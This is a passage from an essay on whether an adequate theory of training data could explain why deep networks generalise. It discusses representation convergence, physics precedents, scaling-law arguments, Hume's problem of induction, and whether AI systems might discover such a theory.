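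But success in many domains does not show that simplicity is a guide in every domain. Photographs, speech and text all come from one physical world, often through people, and may share regularities that other data lack. A follower of Norton can treat this common origin as a very broad fact that justifies a bias towards simplicity in each case, while a follower of Solomonoff can treat the same successes as confirmation of a universal rule. The two would disagree about a domain that did not share this origin. Past successes cannot settle that disagreement unless we assume that the new domain resembles the old ones, and David Hume questioned that assumption.

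## Whether an adequate theory of data should be expected

No proposal so far passes all five tests. Theorists may need more time, or there may be no adequate theory to find. The argument by elimination rested on the assumption that an explanation exists, and the exchange under *Quick Paper Review* did not cover in depth the reasons for expecting one.

### Convergence of representations

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared the representations in language models with those in image models, and found that the two kinds of representation grew more alike as the language models became more capable. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever their architecture or type of data. If networks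 trained on photographs and on text represent things in the same way, the natural explanation is that both kinds of data come from the same world.

The amount of convergence depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, takes the ten pictures closest to each picture in the image model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If, on average, three of the ten captions belong to the ten pictures, the score is 0.3. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of pictures with the similarities between the corresponding pairs of captions.

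Large networks can get a high CKA score by chance. For a fixed number of pictures, the score expected by chance rises as layers get wider. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That gives 1,600 chances of a lucky match for two 40-layer models, but only 100 for two 10-layer models.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and repeated the whole calculation many times. They then counted only the part of the real score above the level that 95% of the scores fell below. If that level is 0.4 and the real score is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. The correction changed how closely similarity followed the capability of the language model:

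| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole arrangement, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on exact distances or on the overall arrangement.

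*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA depends on numerical distances as well as on large-scale arrangement. The paper introduces a large-scale measure that counts the links shared by two representations' minimum spanning trees, regardless of their lengths. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the points with the smallest total length. After the same correction, this overlap also tended to grow with model size. It weakened when the measure also required shared links to have similar lengths. At the moderate setting for this requirement, a 1% difference in length cut a link's weight to 0.37.

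Their measure is partly local, however. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues already found.

Other evidence doesn't depend on a measure of distance. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Boaz Barak and two colleagues. They attached the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of a network trained with them. The combination worked almost as well as the network trained with labels, so the later layers could evidently use representations produced by a different kind of training.

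Similar representations could also come from similar learners. Simon and colleagues point out that some convergence follows from the law of large numbers in networks with random features, and from the bias of stochastic gradient descent in linear networks. But shared structure in the data is a much better explanation of why one network groups photographs of dogs and another groups the matching captions, because nothing in a learner alone could lead them to do so.

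This makes a common structure likely, but it doesn't make a simple structure likely. Two accurate maps of Paris would agree however complicated the city was, because both match it.

### Precedents in physics and engineering

Some complicated physical systems have short descriptions, which offers some hope for a theory of data. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but its pressure depends almost entirely on their number, the volume and the temperature. The same formula works for helium. The LessWrong commenter who wanted a theory of data contrasted this behaviour with the strength of a material, which can depend on the particular sample. A pane of glass usually breaks at its worst scratch, so its average properties are a poor guide to the load it can bear. The commenter expects the properties of deep learning to lie on a spectrum between these cases.

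Power laws in physics are a closer comparison. As water is heated under pressure towards its critical temperature of 374°C, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as a power of the number of degrees remaining. The magnetisation of some magnets disappears with the same exponent, about 0.33, although magnets have little else in common with water. The critical temperature, however, depends on the material. Similarly, scaling exponents might depend on a few broad features of data, while the constants in front of the power laws might depend on details.

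Many networks and datasets show the same behaviour, which Simon and colleagues take as a sign that a simple explanation exists. The inference is reasonable, but physicists also have a method, the renormalisation group, for working out which details stop mattering at larger scales, and nobody has a comparable method for text.

Simon and colleagues also point out that engineering has often come before theory. Steam engines prompted the development of thermodynamics, which later explained much more than engines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. For 100°C and 20°C it is 21%, whatever the fuel. Simon and colleagues see no reason for discouragement, since major sciences usually took decades to develop and deep learning's success is recent.

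Steam engines are a favourable example, though. Surgeons have used ether and its successors since 1846, but researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. The history of engineering shows that the lack of a theory today is weak evidence against a theory later, but it doesn't show whether training data are more like steam engines or anaesthetics.

### The variety of text

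The main reason for pessimism about finding an adequate theory of data is that people write about so many subjects. To continue the sentence "The boiling point of ethanol is" correctly, a model has to output 78°C. The frequencies of words and the hierarchy of phrases do not imply this number, and a theory that did imply it would have to include some chemistry. To account for text about football results and case law, it would also have to include facts about football and law.

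Suppose that predicting a large body of text well requires 100 million independent facts at 20 bits each, or 250 megabytes in total. Any theory from which one could derive the right continuation in every case would have to contain at least that much information, so it would be an encyclopaedia of those facts.

Simon and colleagues accept that a map of the world at full resolution would be as large as the world, and want a theory that gives up detail for insight. This works for facts, since nobody expects population genetics to list every genome, but it is less clear that it works for abilities. Writing a program might depend on a few general skills, which a short theory could cover, or on thousands of separate conventions about libraries and error messages. If it depends mostly on the conventions, a theory that omits them would not explain the ability.

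Barak notes that in classical statistics, a mixture of data from two sources is harder to learn from than either source alone. More encouragingly, deep networks that learn general-purpose representations usually benefit from diverse data, much as practising algebra does not make a student worse at calculus. Different sources must therefore have something in common that networks can use.

Even so, Barak strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists, and thinks that different aspects of it need different approaches. The essay supports this view with comparisons, but gives no argument that a theory is impossible. One comparison is with astronomy, where Ptolemy's model had many adjustable parts and predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's original model. But Copernicus's model was simpler and eventually led to Newton's, which was both simple and accurate. Geneticists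 may have to choose between simplicity and accuracy, because the best prediction of a disease may use a very large number of genes, while a researcher deciding what to study in the laboratory needs a short list. Researchers seeking a theory of data could face the same choice.

Barak also recalls a pessimistic forecast that proved wrong. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that general-purpose neural networks would not solve hard problems of perception unless designers built in the important properties by hand. They based this on respectable reasoning about the limits of statistical estimation.

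### Usefulness and the change of course in interpretability

LawrenceC's doubts about a theory of data were more practical. Deep learning engineers had told LawrenceC that academic theory of the learner had not been useful for large language models. A theory of data might do better, because AI companies run many experiments to decide which text to train on, and a theory that predicted the results would save them some of that work. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that changing the training text altered the relation between losses far more than changing the architecture did, which is some reason to expect more from a theory of data than from a theory of the learner.

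A recent decision at Anthropic might seem to support the pessimists. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

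A complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people catch less by reading their output. Developers also need to find out why models have misbehaved in particular incidents. A team could accept all this and still believe that a full explanation is possible in the long run. The team still plans to do basic research on how models generalise.

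Not all interpretability researchers share this pessimism either. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

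If Cammarata is right, a network can look incomprehensible for reasons that have nothing to do with its data. Anthropic's change of course would then be weak evidence about whether the data are too complicated for a theory. A theory of data also has a different aim from interpretability, because it could predict the average performance of many networks without describing how any of them works inside. The difficulties of interpretability matter more for a theory meant to explain particular abilities. If the mechanisms behind an ability reflect thousands of separate regularities in text, a theory of text would have to account for them too.

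### Theories of coarse quantities

Perhaps the answer lies between these views, and theorists will explain coarse quantities, such as average loss and scaling exponents, but never particular abilities. Similarly, seismologists know that earthquakes of magnitude 5 are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 6, but cannot predict when the next earthquake will happen.

Figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026 show how far apart loss and ability can be. Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that the industry use pretraining loss as a speed limit. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these values for OpenAI's models, with scores on the capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

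| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both o1 and o3. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. A perfect theory of pretraining loss would therefore have given the same forecast for GPT-4o and o1. A broader theory of data could try to include the tasks used in reinforcement learning, but it would then have to account for the model helping to create its own training examples.

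Under the middle position, a theory would not have to pass the test of reach, but it could in principle still pass the other four. The recent derivation of exponents from language statistics is an attempt at such a theory.

How much a theory of average test error would explain depends on the question it is meant to answer. It could solve the puzzle raised by the random-label experiment, which was about average test error in image classifiers. With language models, people mostly want to know why a system trained to predict text can translate, prove theorems or write software, and a theory of average error alone would not explain that.

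Theory may also come to predict finer patterns than average error. Barak and colleagues found that how difficult an image is to classify is similar across different families of networks, so two classifiers that are both 90% accurate tend to fail on many of the same images. Because this pattern holds across networks, it probably reflects something in the data. *piramid progress and plans* describes a research programme that aims to predict such patterns. Its theory already predicts the pattern of correlated successes and failures for networks with random features, and the next goal is to extend it to networks that learn their features. Theorists might be able to predict some abilities this way, by predicting which kinds of question a network will get right together.

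### Why the world has learnable structure

Even if a successful theory of data showed that networks generalise because text and images have structure at many scales, we could still ask why text and images have that structure.

A possible answer starts with hierarchy. Suppose that text divides into ten broad topics, each topic into ten narrower ones, and so on. A regularity that belongs to a narrow topic is useful a tenth as often as one that belongs to the broader topic above it, but there are ten times as many of them. Let r be the total amount of predictive information at one level divided by the total at the level above. A model that learns the broadest regularities first, and learns N of them, gets through about log₁₀ N levels. The share of the information it has not learned is then

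r^(log₁₀ N) = N^(log₁₀ r)

which is a power law. If r is 0.8, the exponent is about −0.097, and halving what remains takes about 1,300 times as many regularities. This is the slow, steady improvement that scaling laws describe.

A learner keeps making progress as it grows only if r is slightly below 1. If r is 0.1, a model that has learned the first 110 regularities has 99% of the information, so a larger model has little left to learn. If r is 2 and the tree has 30 levels, half the information is in the bottom level. A model that had learned the top nine levels, about a billion regularities, would have less than a millionth of the total, and the rest would look like noise.

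Such a balance could come from hierarchy, or from the mixture of unrelated sources in a large dataset. A chemistry textbook and a podcast each have their own regularities, and together they have structure at more scales than either does alone. But mixing is not always enough. Pooling the results of thousands of coins with different biases can produce power-law frequencies, yet a learner has nothing left to learn once it has estimated each coin's bias. The world must also be far more complicated than the learner, or a large enough model would run out of things to learn.

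The weak point in this answer is the value of r. Hierarchy explains why narrow regularities are rarer and more numerous than broad ones, but not why their rarity and number should almost cancel. One can get r = 1 by assuming that the information at each level divides among the topics below without gain or loss, but this assumes the balance that needs explaining. Observed scaling laws are not independent evidence for this balance either, since Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in networks trained on random walks, which have no hierarchy of topics.

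A bolder version of the answer uses a selection argument. If r is far below 1, a simple learner soon learns everything worth knowing, so a more general one has no advantage, and if r is above 1, no learner makes progress. General intelligence would therefore arise only in worlds where r is close to 1, so any beings who ask why their world is learnable will live in a learnable one.

Selection arguments can be sound. Most planets are too hot or too cold for liquid water, and people live on one that has it because they could not have evolved on the others. This explains our location because there are many planets, but it does not explain how the Earth got its water. Likewise, the argument about r would not explain what produces the balance in our world and, unlike with planets, we know of only one world to which it could apply.

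The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Human intelligence could evolve only if the things that affected survival, such as weather, prey and other people, had structure. Our ancestors gained nothing from regularities in protein sequences or in the trillionth token of web text, yet networks learn from both. A creature could also benefit from general learning in a world with r = 0.5, where each level it masters leaves half of the remaining information unlearned.

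Selection works better as an explanation of which data we have. People write about things they understand, in language other people can learn, so text has already been filtered by learners with limited brains. Researchers are also more likely to publish results when networks succeed on a dataset than when they fail. If such selection matters much, networks should do worse on measurements that no person has selected or interpreted. Their success with protein sequences suggests that human selection is not the whole explanation, though biologists chose which proteins to study.

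### Hume's problem

A selection argument does not show that the world will stay structured, because a world that had rich structure until noon today and then lost it would have produced the same people and the same training data.

David Hume described the general problem in 1739. Any inference from what we have observed to what we have not assumes that the two are alike. Logic cannot prove this, because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise. Experience cannot prove it either, since arguing that such inferences will work because they have worked before is another inference of the same kind.

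Suppose a theorist measures the statistics of all text written up to the end of 2026 and correctly derives how well a model will predict that text. To apply the result to text written in 2027, the theorist has to assume that its statistics will be the same. Learning theorists make the same assumption when they treat training and test examples as draws from one distribution, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that they need some assumption of this sort.

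A more detailed description of past data would not remove the need for the assumption. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that the same observations always support incompatible rules. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before 2030 and blue otherwise. The two rules disagree about an emerald first examined in 2031.

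An explanation of generalisation has to account for how networks perform on test sets that researchers have already used. It can take as given that those test sets resemble the training data, so it does not have to solve Hume's problem of how to justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Engineers can explain why a bridge carries its load without proving that steel will be as strong tomorrow. If a theory of data needed such a proof, so would every other science.

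The explanation does need to include an account of which regularities must persist for a network to keep working. Identifying them is an ordinary empirical problem. A model trained before an election may name the wrong president afterwards, although its grammar is still correct. By comparing text from 2015 with text from 2025, researchers could estimate how quickly different kinds of regularity change, and so which of a model's abilities are likely to last. They would still rely on induction, but no more than meteorologists do. A theory would need something like these estimates to pass the test of reach.

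### Whether AI systems might find a theory

People may not have to find the theory themselves. Simon and colleagues considered the objection that AI will understand deep learning before we do. They thought AI systems were unlikely to suddenly solve the problem on their own, and expected breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. AI has since become much better at mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 helped to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers (72news.ru, *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ*, 2026).

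Finding a theory of data differs from proving an existing conjecture, because nobody has yet stated the theorem that would explain why language models generalise. But researchers can test proposals against plenty of measured loss curves, and small training runs are cheap, so AI systems could try out far more candidate theories than people have.

People might not understand the result. The same article, which reports on a book extract by the science journalist Grace Huckins, quotes the physicist Mario Krenn. He expects computers to produce physics solutions that physicists can no longer follow. Krenn finds this unacceptable because the purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles, but he thinks other tools, perhaps neural networks themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

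Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tested whether people can learn from a network in this way. Kim searched AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, for concepts that human players did not already have, and kept those that a weaker network could learn. Chess grandmasters then studied positions from games in which AlphaZero had used these concepts. Afterwards they solved more chess puzzles than before, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas. Kim acknowledges that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would hardly be satisfied with a method of solving problems that they could not explain to colleagues.

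Whether we should expect an adequate theory of data depends largely on why people have not found one. If a short theory exists but is hard to discover, an AI system could discover it and teach it to us, as Newton's successors taught mechanics to students who could never have invented it. If the shortest accurate theory of text is hundreds of megabytes long, people could not learn all of it, however well it was taught. An AI system might still use such a theory to predict a new model's abilities, and people could check the predictions and study the theory a piece at a time.
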